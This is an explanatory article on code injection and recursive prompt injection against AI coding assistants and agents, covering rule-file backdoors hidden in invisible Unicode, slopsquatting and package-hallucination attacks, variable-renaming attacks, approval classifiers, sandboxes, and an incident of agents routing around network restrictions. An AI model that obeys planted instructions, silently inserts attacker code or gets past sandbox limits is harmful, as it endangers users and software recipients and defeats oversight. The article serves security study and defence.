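# Code injection and recursive prompt injection in AI systems that generate or execute code

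## How AI systems write and run code, and where outside text gets in

Many programmers now use AI systems that write code, and many of those systems also run it. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The text a model has available when it produces its next output is its context. This text comes from the user, the product's developer, and whoever wrote the files, web pages and bug reports that the system reads as it works. Code injection here means manipulating an AI system so that it generates or executes code that serves an attacker. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, which means placing text in the context so that the model follows their instructions instead of the user's or developer's. In recursive injection, the planted text makes a model generate further instructions, which then act on the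 same model later or on another model.

### Three kinds of system

Code completion came first. As a programmer types, the editor sends the model the code around the cursor and snippets from other open files, then shows the model's proposed continuation, visibly set apart. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions in Copilot, its coding assistant, describes this process, in which nothing enters the file until the user accepts it. Outside text can already reach the model this way, because an open file may come from somebody else's project. But even an accepted suggestion does nothing until a person runs it.

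Other applications turn a request in ordinary language into code and run it immediately. For example, a user might upload a spreadsheet and ask which region sold most. The security researcher Park explains in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* that code helps because language models are unreliable at arithmetic, while a short script gets the sum right. In ChatGPT's data-analysis feature, which Park tested in 2024, the model writes a Python script, the script runs in a container (an isolated software environment with its own files), and the result goes back into the conversation. An assistant for a company database works in much the same way, but writes a query instead of a script.

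Few users of such a tool will read the code, so the tool often acts on text without anyone checking the code first. What an attacker could gain depends on where the code runs. ChatGPT's container resets when the session ends and holds little beyond the user's own uploads, though Park points out that even there one poisoned file could lead to hours of tampering with the user's other documents. A database assistant can access whatever its database account can.

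A coding agent is a language model in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) places the shift to agents in about 2024, after completion tools and then chat assistants. A completion tool makes one suggestion and stops, whereas an agent feeds the result of each action back to the model, which uses it to choose the next one. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes runs that chain dozens of actions.

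### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a well-meaning stranger files a bug report with a small open-source project, saying that some users cannot log in. The maintainer opens a coding agent in the project folder and asks it to fix the bug.

The agent program first assembles the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex does this. The program builds a list of items and gives each a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority). It starts with the product's own instructions and the tool descriptions, then adds a note on what the agent may do without permission, the project's standing instructions, and finally the maintainer's request. The standing instructions come from rule files, which are project files that a coding agent loads automatically. Teams use them to record how to run the tests or which style to follow. Codex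 adds these instructions under the user role, and Anthropic likewise describes Claude Code's rule file as arriving in a user message. The rule file therefore has the same priority as the user's own request. This is harmless if the maintainer wrote the file, but a file that came with a downloaded project puts a stranger's text into the context before the agent starts work.

Outside text also gets in through bug reports, which are meant to let strangers write to a project. GitHub acknowledges that people can hide messages in the reports its cloud-based agent works on. It therefore withholds comments from people who lack permission to change the project, and strips out text that a human reader would not see, such as comments in the page's markup. The agent still receives the report's visible text once a maintainer assigns the report to it.

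The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request, here to run the project's tests. The agent program checks whether the call needs approval and, if the check passes, runs the command, turning the model's text into action. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a very similar task, in which three tests fail. The program appends the test output to the context and sends the whole context to the model again. That output can include text written by strangers, for instance in an error message from a software package that the project uses, even though it looks as if it came entirely from the machine running the tests.

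In that trace, the model next requests two files, the login code and its tests. Their contents enter the context, including any comments that past contributors left in them. The model then requests an edit to the project and a second test run, which passes. The second run executes the code that the model has just written. Permission to edit a file and permission to run the tests each look modest, but together they let the model write a program and run it.

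Everything the agent reads stays in its prompt for some time. In Bolin's account, each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, unchanged, until the conversation grows so long that the program replaces it with a shorter version. A sentence from the bug report is therefore still in the prompt many commands later. Blocking an action doesn't remove the sentence either. The model receives the refusal as another message and usually tries another way.

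Larger projects give outside text more ways in. A skill is a stored package of instructions or code that an agent can retrieve and use for a task. Claude Code puts a short description of each skill in the context at the start and loads the full text when the task seems to call for it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, such as a team's chat channels or its database. Whoever runs an MCP server, the program at the other end of the connection, supplies the text of both its tool descriptions and their results. Anthropic reviews the connections it lists in its directory but does not audit the security of any MCP server. Claude Code also keeps notes from past sessions and loads the beginning of those notes into new sessions, so text that affects the notes can affect later sessions too.

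### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the system's own input box, as a member of the public might do with a shop's database assistant. The person using a coding agent normally owns the machine and doesn't want to attack it. The danger there is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a file, web page or bug report.

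A language model may follow an order it finds in a bug report because it receives commands and data through one channel. Ordinary software keeps the two apart, so a web browser can display the same report without carrying out the order. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, see this as the root of the problem because the developer's request, the project files and live outside data all arrive as a single stream of tokens (word fragments), with no structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. The Stack quotes a researcher, Stepankin, making the same point about Microsoft's editor VS Code. The editor keeps tool output, user prompts and system messages in separate fields, but the server then blends them into one text for the model.

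The roles in Codex's list are meant to restore some of that boundary. Developers can train a model to give more weight to a system message than to a tool's output, and Maloyan and Namiot conclude that such training reduces attacks without eliminating them. Even with better labels, a useful agent has to follow some instructions in the text it reads. A report that login should accept capital letters is in effect an instruction, and a rule file consists almost entirely of instructions. The model must judge which instructions belong to the job the user gave it, and an attacker can write one that seems to belong.

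A chatbot's wrong judgement usually produces bad text, which the user can read and reject. Liu and colleagues note that an agent's wrong judgement can produce commands, edits, installed packages and network requests.

### Approval prompts and sandboxes

Coding agents have two main controls between a proposed command and its effects. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the approval policy from the sandbox. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and get permission. The sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the running code can reach, regardless of what anyone has approved.

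The simplest approval prompt shows the user a command and waits for a yes or no. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The article also describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a study environment, and people might look more carefully when their own files are at stake. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if approving had become a habit.

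Anthropic responded by having a second model do the approval check in the user's place. This classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and current versions of Claude Code turn it on by default in the terminal and in VS Code. The approval check in the bug-fix story may therefore well involve no person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the material the agent has read, so text planted in that material can't reach it directly. According to the article, edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them later, so the classifier would not check a harmful change to the login code.

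A sandbox limits what a command can do, whether or not anyone has judged the command safe. On a user's own computer, Codex by default lets commands write only within the project folder and temporary directories, and gives them no network access. Anthropic argues that its own sandbox needs both kinds of restriction, because a hijacked agent could send out secret keys if the network were open, and could change files to escape the sandbox if the file system were open. The sandbox built into Claude Code restricts shell commands, but according to Anthropic, the agent's file-editing tools and any MCP servers run outside it unless the user puts the whole program inside a stronger boundary. Codex does not sandbox MCP tools either. An agent must be able to change the project to fix a bug, so the project itself stays exposed in almost any useful setup.

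### Whose privileges the agent holds

A coding agent on a laptop runs with the rights of the user who started it. Anthropic says that in the terminal, Claude Code can run "any command you could run". The agent needs those rights to install packages, run tests and save changes to the project. The operating system checks which account issued a command, but has no record of whose text led the agent to issue it. A stranger who can steer an unconfined agent therefore has something close to remote code execution, the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine.

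Credentials are the obvious target. A developer's account typically holds keys and tokens that let programs log in to code hosts and cloud providers. An attacker can copy one with a file read and a network request, then use it without the agent or the laptop until it expires or someone revokes it. Claude Code can restore files that the agent has edited, but restoring them doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen key.

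Altered code can do damage even if the agent has no network access. Once a changed line is in the project, it spreads to colleagues' computers, build servers and customers' machines, and runs with whatever privileges are available on each. Blocking network access can stop a key from being sent out, but it doesn't remove the altered line, so whoever reviews the change has to catch it.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that code from an agent can use the files, credentials and network available in its environment. Companies that run agents on their own servers can restrict what is available there. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credential outside the virtual machine (a simulated computer) and gives the session a short-lived substitute. OpenAI removes stored secrets before the agent starts work. GitHub lets its agent write to only one branch (a separate line of changes) and requires a person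 to review and merge the result.

### Counting successes

Most of the numbers in this field are attack success rates, meaning the share of either attack attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two measures can differ widely. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 indirect-injection scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with an automatic reviewer, 42 of the 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. Those successes could have come from as few as five scenarios (7%) or as many as 42 (58%). The number of scenarios matters more when an attacker can retry freely. The same test recorded no successes against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But the attacks were developed by optimising against an older Claude model, and an adaptive attack, revised in response to the system or defence under test, could do better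 against any of these models.

There are several kinds of public evidence on these attacks. A theoretical argument can show that a defence must fail under stated assumptions, but not how often it fails in practice. Controlled experiments show that an attack works on particular models in a particular set-up. A flaw reported in a released product shows that an attack was possible, but usually not that anyone carried one out. Attacks observed in real use show that people have exploited such flaws, but include only the attacks that somebody noticed. Measured success rates and trials of defences quantify the risk only for the attacks that the testers tried.

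## Theory and classification of code injection and recursive injection

Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds each command by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the search box can change what the command does. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the blank. The database never treats that value as part of the command.

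In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against carrying the comparison with SQL injection too far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model uses every token in the same way, to predict the next one. Marks that label a passage as data are part of the same token stream, and training only makes the model less likely to obey commands in that passage. Nothing inside the model therefore guarantees that a passage will never act as a command. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

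*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) wraps identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trains probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect the role the model assigned to each passage. When a tag conflicted with the style of the text, the model's activations followed the style, so text written to sound like a more trusted speaker looked like text from that speaker. This suggests that a model treats a role tag as one of several clues to a text's role.

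### How much the argument proves

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. They define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control, under which a model's control decisions may depend on the meaning of an untrusted text but not on its encoding. Control decisions include whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory. Two bug reports with the same meaning should lead to the same decisions, even if one ends in a string of meaningless characters.

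The proof has three parts. First, if trusted and untrusted texts produce overlapping internal representations in the model, nobody can perfectly recover a text's source from those representations. When both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even an ideal guesser is wrong 5% of the time. Second, untrusted text feeds into the same computation that produces the control decisions, as it must for the model to use it. Third, one meaning has an unlimited number of encodings and training covers only a finite number, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee the property.

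That conclusion is reasonable, but the next step in the proof doesn't follow. A defence that cannot guarantee the same decision on an untested encoding will not necessarily make a different one, so the proof doesn't show that perfect control is impossible. A model may well behave correctly on an untested input. A model that refused every request would satisfy the definition perfectly, though it would be useless.

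The first part also assumes that representations overlap deep in the model. A given word starts with the same representation wherever it appears, so overlap at the input is certain. In deeper layers, representations also reflect position and surrounding text, so Pant and colleagues have to assume the overlap there. They support the assumption with measurements on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Of the five layers measured, system prompts and user messages were furthest apart at layer 8 and closer together again by the last. But the two collections also differ in subject and style, so the measurements don't isolate the effect of the source. In a separate test, two small models refused all five injection techniques tried on them, although the wording and length of their answers changed.

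A more basic limit is that the property is about encoding, so the theorem is more relevant to disguised attacks than to ordinary ones. A bug report that plainly asks an agent to run a command differs in meaning from one that doesn't, and the definition lets the model respond differently to the two. A model could therefore satisfy the definition and still obey every clearly worded injection.

The theorem's stated scope excludes designs that keep trusted and untrusted text apart inside the model, and systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides on tool calls, so it does not prove that injection is unavoidable in every system. A sandbox that blocks network access, for example, does so regardless of what the model has read. The theorem therefore shows that the model alone cannot guarantee safety, but leaves open what the surrounding system can guarantee. In a coding agent, however,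 no outside mechanism chooses what the model writes in a file it is allowed to edit.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and checking each request before it becomes an action. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation between instructions and data that a model has merely learned. The paper also questions whether even perfect separation would be enough. An agent that obeyed nothing in its data could not learn to use a new programming interface from the documentation, and might fail at many useful tasks. An attacker could still do harm without giving any instructions, for instance by supplying false data that ends up as an argument in a legitimate tool call.

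Outside controls can fail too. The same paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal training and evaluation, without any outsider steering them. The sandbox blocked direct connections, but the agents used a shared package service that could make requests on their behalf. An outside control gives a guarantee only if every route to the protected resource passes through it and its policy is right. Turning a request in ordinary language into such a policy remains unsolved. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports broad agreement in the field that prompt injection is in practice "not solvable, only containable". That is a judgement by practitioners, and it claims more than the theorem establishes.

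### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead of a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into misusing its rights. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A university lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, explains that a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to update the system's billing file, but ordinary users did not. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and when a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permissions, which included writing to that file.

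The compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the system, and nothing recorded which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. Users could then give the compiler capabilities only for files they already had the right to write.

A coding agent is in a similar position when it reads a stranger's bug report while holding the maintainer's permissions. Hardy's compiler could be confused only through the file name, a flaw programmers could fix, but any sentence an agent reads might misdirect it. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a misled model can do.

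David C recommends a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This suits an assistant that summarises email from strangers, but it suits the bug-fixing agent less well. The person who filed the report has no right to change the project, so an agent with only that person's rights could not fix the bug. The maintainer wants the agent to act on part of the report with the maintainer's own authority, which requires some way to decide which part.

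Whether an agent should obey an instruction in a document depends on what the user wanted, and can't be determined from the wording alone. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the agent should summarise the sentence rather than obey it, but if the user wanted the agent to do whatever the document asks, it should obey. A database only has to distinguish the command from other text, while an agent must also determine what the user has authorised. Even a perfect label on every token's origin would therefore not be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction.

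### Two meanings of "recursive"

The term "recursive injection" has a broad and a narrow sense. The broad sense comes from *Prompt Injection 2.0* by McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), who work at Preamble, a security company that develops defences against prompt injection. The paper classifies attacks by how the malicious text arrives, what kind of payload it carries, and how the attack spreads or persists. Code injection is a kind of payload and recursive injection is a way of spreading or persisting, so an attack can be both. For example, an injection that leads an agent to write a harmful script is code injection, and it is also recursive if it leads the agent to write itself new instructions.

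The categories overlap somewhat. McHugh and colleagues classify a flaw involving AI-generated SQL and Python as code injection, but malicious prompts that produce SQL queries as "hybrid threats", a separate kind of payload. They define recursive injection as an initial injection that causes an AI system to generate additional prompts "that further compromise its behavior". Their appendix gives the example of a prompt that makes a system alter its own instructions.

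They cite the HackAPrompt paper for this definition, but it describes something narrower. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three language models of the time. Its appendix considers a common defence in which a second model, or a second call to the same one, checks the first model's output for offensive content. An attacker can get the first model to produce an instruction for the checker. In the paper's one worked example, the checker repeated a phrase that the first model had passed along when it should have answered yes or no.

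The appendix gives no success rate for this technique. One of the ten competition challenges passed the output of a first call into a second, and contestants solved it within days, along with every other challenge except the last. The second call was not a safety check, so the result shows only that instructions could carry over from one call to the next in 2023 models. In *Recursive Injection*, a tutorial last updated in March 2025, Schulhoff still uses the term in its narrow sense and calls such attacks difficult because the attacker must account for how the developer built the check. The narrow sense still matters for coding agents because a second model now often decides whether a command may run.

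### Four patterns

Four patterns account for most of what writers describe as recursive:

- **Relay to another model.** One model's output contains an instruction that a second model reads. The second may be a checker, or another agent working on the same task.
- **Changed standing instructions.** The model rewrites text that it will later load as guidance, such as a rule file.
- **Stored memory or skills.** The model saves an instruction in its notes or in a reusable skill, and a later session retrieves it.
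- **Self-replication.** The injected text makes a model reproduce that text in output that other models will read. Morris II, an experimental worm that spread between email assistants, is the best-known example.

The table shows which of them count as recursive under each definition. The broad definition in the last column requires only that a model generate instructions that later steer it or another model.

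| Pattern | Schulhoff and colleagues | McHugh and colleagues | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay to another model | Yes, if the second model checks the first | Between agents, no: they class it as multi-agent infection | Yes |
| Changed standing instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stored memory or skills | No | Yes, if the stored text affects the same system later | Yes |
| Self-replication | Only if the copied text instructs a checker | No: they class it with AI worms | Yes |

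The HackAPrompt example fits the definition from McHugh and colleagues only if the two models count as one system. McHugh and colleagues also write that one compromised agent can "recursively infect" others, although they put such infection in a different class. Readers of this literature therefore have to check which pattern a writer means by "recursive".

The broad definition needs a limit because a coding agent adds its output to its context at every step, so any hijack that lasts several steps involves a model reading its own output. A useful test is whether the generated text could still steer a model after the attacker's original text is deleted. All four patterns can pass this test, but a series of bad commands within one session does not necessarily pass. The test is also useful in practice, because deleting a poisoned bug report does not remove a rule that the agent has already saved.

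Some related cases fall outside even the broad definition. If an agent loads a malicious skill published by an attacker, this is ordinary indirect injection, because no model generated the instruction. If an injected agent switches off its own approval prompts, later attacks become easier, but the agent has changed a setting in the program around the model without giving the model a new instruction.

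### The January 2026 review

Maloyan and Namiot's review classifies attacks on coding agents by delivery, modality and propagation, and presents this three-dimensional scheme as novel. McHugh and colleagues had published a scheme with the same three dimensions four months earlier, which the review does not cite, though the categories within each dimension differ. Maloyan and Namiot divide propagation into single-shot, persistent and viral attacks, with no recursive class. Changed settings and poisoned memory count as persistent, and spread between agents counts as viral. They treat code injection separately, as one of the attacker's objectives, and use the term to mean inserting backdoors, malware or vulnerable code.

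Some of the review's figures are inconsistent or unexplained. The abstract gives 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but the list of contributions in the body gives 31 and 12. The abstract describes 78 studies from 2021 to 2026, but the literature search covered only January 2024 to December 2025. The review includes no replication experiments and takes its success rates from other people's work, yet it states that 73% of "tested platforms" fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, without describing the tests. Its comparison table rates five platforms, and 73% of five is not a whole number.

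Maloyan and Namiot also report one result inconsistently. Citing a study by Nasr and colleagues of adaptive attacks on published defences, they give the success rates as above 78% in one section and above 90% in another. Their reference list credits the HackAPrompt title to two researchers who wrote a different paper. These problems do not undermine the studies that the review collects, and it is a useful guide to them, but the original studies are a more reliable source for figures.

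### Taxonomies from late 2026

Two later taxonomies take nearly opposite approaches. PIAtlas (Damianakis and Psounis, October 2026) classifies an attack only by how the attacker constructed the injected text. Its six classes correspond to what the text manipulates: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how legible it is to inspection, the reason to comply, the situation or role it sets up, or the form of the response. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how the attack is delivered and what its goal is. It therefore treats memory poisoning and injection between agents as new channels for familiar constructions, and it gives a recursive attack the same label as a single-step attack with the same wording.

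Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled several thousand of them. They found that attacks usually combine several techniques drawn from only a few of the six mechanisms, and that common benchmarks leave some constructions untested. This narrow focus is useful for building a detector that reads incoming text, but it offers little help in deciding whether an agent may write to its own memory.

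Chang and colleagues (November 2026) classify the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that receives it. They use nine dimensions with two categories each, and include a dimension only if it affects which defences work. One dimension is whether the injection aims to modify the agent's own state. Their example is an assistant with long-term memory whose defence limits what text from untrusted sources can cause. If an injection gets the assistant to store a malicious rule, the assistant may treat that rule as trusted guidance in a later session, and the defence no longer applies to it. Protecting against such injections also requires controlling what the agent writes to memory and how it reuses it.

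That dimension covers changed standing instructions and stored memory, two of the four recursive patterns. None of the nine dimensions records whether an injection copies itself or passes from one agent to the next, so the scheme has no distinct label for self-replication or relay.

Chang and colleagues have no code injection category either, but another of their dimensions usefully separates injections that change which actions an agent selects from those that change only the content of its actions or outputs. Running a command nobody asked for is a different action, while adding a harmful line to an edit the user requested changes only the content. A rule that restricts which tools the agent can use may stop the unwanted command, but it will let the edit through.

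## Experiments in which assistants are led to write harmful code

When an attack changes only the code an agent writes, the result looks like finished work. For example, a maintainer who asked for a login fix sees that the agent edited the login code. The harm comes later, when a person or another program runs that code. It may contain an insecure function, a hidden backdoor, or a dependency (an outside package that the program downloads and uses) that the attacker controls.

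The delay gives defenders a chance to catch the code in tests or review. If they miss it, the harm reaches everyone who uses the software, whereas immediate execution mainly threatens the developer.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that pip, the standard installer for Python packages, can run a package's own code during installation, so installing a malicious package can be enough to run harmful code. A chat assistant that recommends such a package leaves the installation to the user, but an agent may install it in the same session.

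The meaning of a success rate in these experiments depends on whether the harmful code ran or only appeared in the model's output. It also depends on the baseline, because models write insecure code even when nobody is attacking them. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which early code-generating models produced code with well-known types of vulnerability 40% of the time.

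### Insecure code from harmless edits

Attacks on the first code completion tools are now mostly of historical interest. Maloyan and Namiot write that the threats to tools from 2020 to 2022 were limited to poisoned training data and manipulated output. Some other early attacks required access to the model's internal parameters or control of an editor extension that could rewrite the user's prompts, and an outsider attacking a commercial product usually has neither.

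Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, assumed a more ordinary attacker, a contributor to a shared project who renames variables. The renamed code works as before and contains no instructions, so a reviewer has little reason to object and a filter for injected commands would not detect it. The attack relies on the assistant adding nearby project code to its prompt. All seven assistants the researchers surveyed did this automatically, and none let developers view, limit or log what it added.

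The attacker runs a copy of the victim's set-up and tries different names until the model's answer gets worse. Some models return probabilities for their output, which can guide the search. Combining two renamings that each lower a model's confidence tends to lower it further, and less confident answers are more often wrong.

Štorek and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. Each prompt contained a Python task, three solved problems as context, and an instruction to follow the context's style and naming. An attack on the security benchmark succeeded only if the resulting code passed every functional test and failed at least one security test. On average, 52% of attacks succeeded, with 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and 50% for GPT 4.1.

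These rates count only tasks that the model got right without an attack, so they exclude insecure code that it would have written anyway. Without an attack, the models passed only 36% to 52% of the security tasks on the first try. The benchmark is small, so the rates for individual models are rough.

On the security tasks, each attack took an average of about 2,900 to 5,900 queries, depending on the model and search method. An innocent renaming would therefore rarely have this effect, and the attacker needs a fairly good copy of the victim's context. But the attacker runs the search on their own account, where the victim can't see it.

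The resulting flaws were hard to spot. In the three cases the researchers examined closely, the insecure version lacked a check that the safe version had, such as validation of a user's input. Ordinary bugs could be just as subtle. One attacked model wrote a function for differentiating polynomials that failed only when the polynomial was a constant. On almost half the tasks in one general programming benchmark, at least one attacked model wrote faulty code that passed more than 90% of the tests.

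The researchers also tried the attack on GitHub Copilot. Renaming one variable led it to write a database query vulnerable to SQL injection, although it had suggested a safe one before, and this held across several sessions. The test ran in a simulated environment with no real users, and the researchers believe GitHub has since fixed this case. They did not test agents, and the models are now old. Later experiments have focused on rule files and skills.

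### A backdoor through a rule file

In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security published *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025), which demonstrated an attack using a planted rule file. The file appeared to recommend good practice for web pages, but it also contained instructions in invisible Unicode characters that a model can read. When the researchers asked for a simple web page, both Copilot and Cursor, another AI code editor, added a script from an outside address without mentioning it in their replies. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the hidden text presented the script as a security requirement under company policy and told the assistant not to mention it.

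Such a script would run in the browser of anyone who opened the page, so any harm would fall on the site's visitors. The demonstration showed only that the assistants generated the code. Karliner gives no success rate, number of attempts or comparison run with a clean rule file. The missing comparison matters little, because an assistant has no reason to load a script from that particular address unless instructed to. But without a count of attempts, the demonstration doesn't show how reliable the attack was.

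Cursor replied that users were responsible for the risk and that its product had no vulnerability. GitHub likewise said that users must review the suggestions they accept, but on May 1, 2025, it began to display a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps people find invisible instructions but doesn't flag harmful rules written in visible text.

Rule files are attractive to attackers because one file affects all of every team member's later sessions in the project, and it often remains in place when someone copies the project. Rule files can also lead an agent to run commands immediately, as in the AIShellJack experiments.

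### Packages that do not exist

Most modern programs depend on packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can upload a package. Package hallucination occurs when a model names a package that does not exist. Usually the installation fails and the programmer looks for the right name. But if an attacker has already registered the invented name, the programmer installs the attacker's code instead. Security researchers call registering such names slopsquatting. The attacker only has to guess which names the model will invent, and doesn't need to plant anything in its context.

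An early test by Bar Lanyado suggested that such guesses could succeed. As Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado found a name that models kept inventing and registered a harmless package under it. The package had 30,000 downloads in three months. The figure doesn't show how many of those downloads followed a model's suggestion, or whether anyone used the package afterwards.

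In a measurement study published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow, along with tasks based on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Only 7% of the output contained an explicit installation command, so they also asked each model which packages its code needed, and separately which packages the original task needed, as a user might after seeing an error. They then checked every name against lists of the registries' contents from January 2024.

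The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. That share averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 distinct names.

An attacker needs invented names that the models produce repeatedly. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared every time in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%. Of the invented names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Few looked like typing errors, since only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name. Almost 9% were real JavaScript packages that the model had assigned to the wrong language.

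For ethical reasons, Spracklen and colleagues did not register any of the names, so their study measures opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. Because no attacker influenced the models, its hallucination rates are also a baseline for experiments that try to provoke them.

Checking that a package exists does not prevent the attack once the attacker has registered the name. Spracklen and colleagues tried to make models invent fewer package names. Further training on valid answers cut one DeepSeek model's error rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but also cut its score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Supplying the model with relevant real package names lowered the error rate to 12.2% without retraining.

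The gap between open and commercial models has since narrowed, at least among the strongest. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names mentioned did not exist, and the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, fell within that range. The comparison with 2024 is approximate, because Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements (the lines that load a package into a program) without asking follow-up questions. Earlier versions of the paper counted some valid import statements as errors, and correcting this lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

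Smaller models can still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the smallest DeepSeek coding model invented 36% of the packages it named for Python and 49% of those for Rust.

Churilov found 104 package names that all five tested models invented, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models with a single package. However, registries block some of these names. Churilov also found that 25 of 2,282 invented names appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register names to protect them. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malware that registries had already removed.

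### Provoking the mistake

An attacker who can plant text can make a model more likely to make mistakes that are useful to the attacker. Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmless Yet Harmful*, rewrote a skill to encourage imagination and thoroughness. The rewritten skill named no package and contained no malicious instructions. On one set of tasks, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B invented a package in 3.5% of its responses with an ordinary skill from a public marketplace, and in 57.8% with the rewritten skill. The effect varies widely between models. For a smaller model from the same family, the rate rose only from 5.2% to 12.3%.

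Hsu and colleagues then tested whether three coding agents would run the installation commands. The agents did so in 60% to 91% of tests with the altered skill, compared with 1% to 3% with the ordinary skill. With a version written to look less suspicious, the rate was 28% to 43%. Claude Code had the highest rate, but the paper's default model is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so that result may be weak evidence about Anthropic's own models. The agents ran real commands, but the packages did not exist, so no attacker's code could run.

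Other attacks steer the model towards a package chosen by the attacker. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust Me, Import This* by altering skills. They measured how often the package's name appeared in the generated code or installation instructions, but did not test installation or execution.

### PackHallu

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, extended the experiment to include execution. Their attack, PackHallu, adds text to a rule file telling the agent to replace a well-known package with a specific substitute. The term "hallucination" is somewhat misleading, because the model takes the substitute's name from the rule file rather than inventing it.

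PackHallu uses a language model to write and revise the planted text. It tests each version on a simulated coding agent, keeps those that work best, and repeats the process. The attacker needs no access to the victim's agent. The full evaluation covered eight agent programs, 13 named models and ten Python packages.

For each package, the researchers built a substitute that worked like the original but also printed a harmless message when a program used it. They put the substitutes in a private copy of the package registry, so the agents could download them without exposing the public to them. All the agents ran in autonomous mode, with no person approving their commands.

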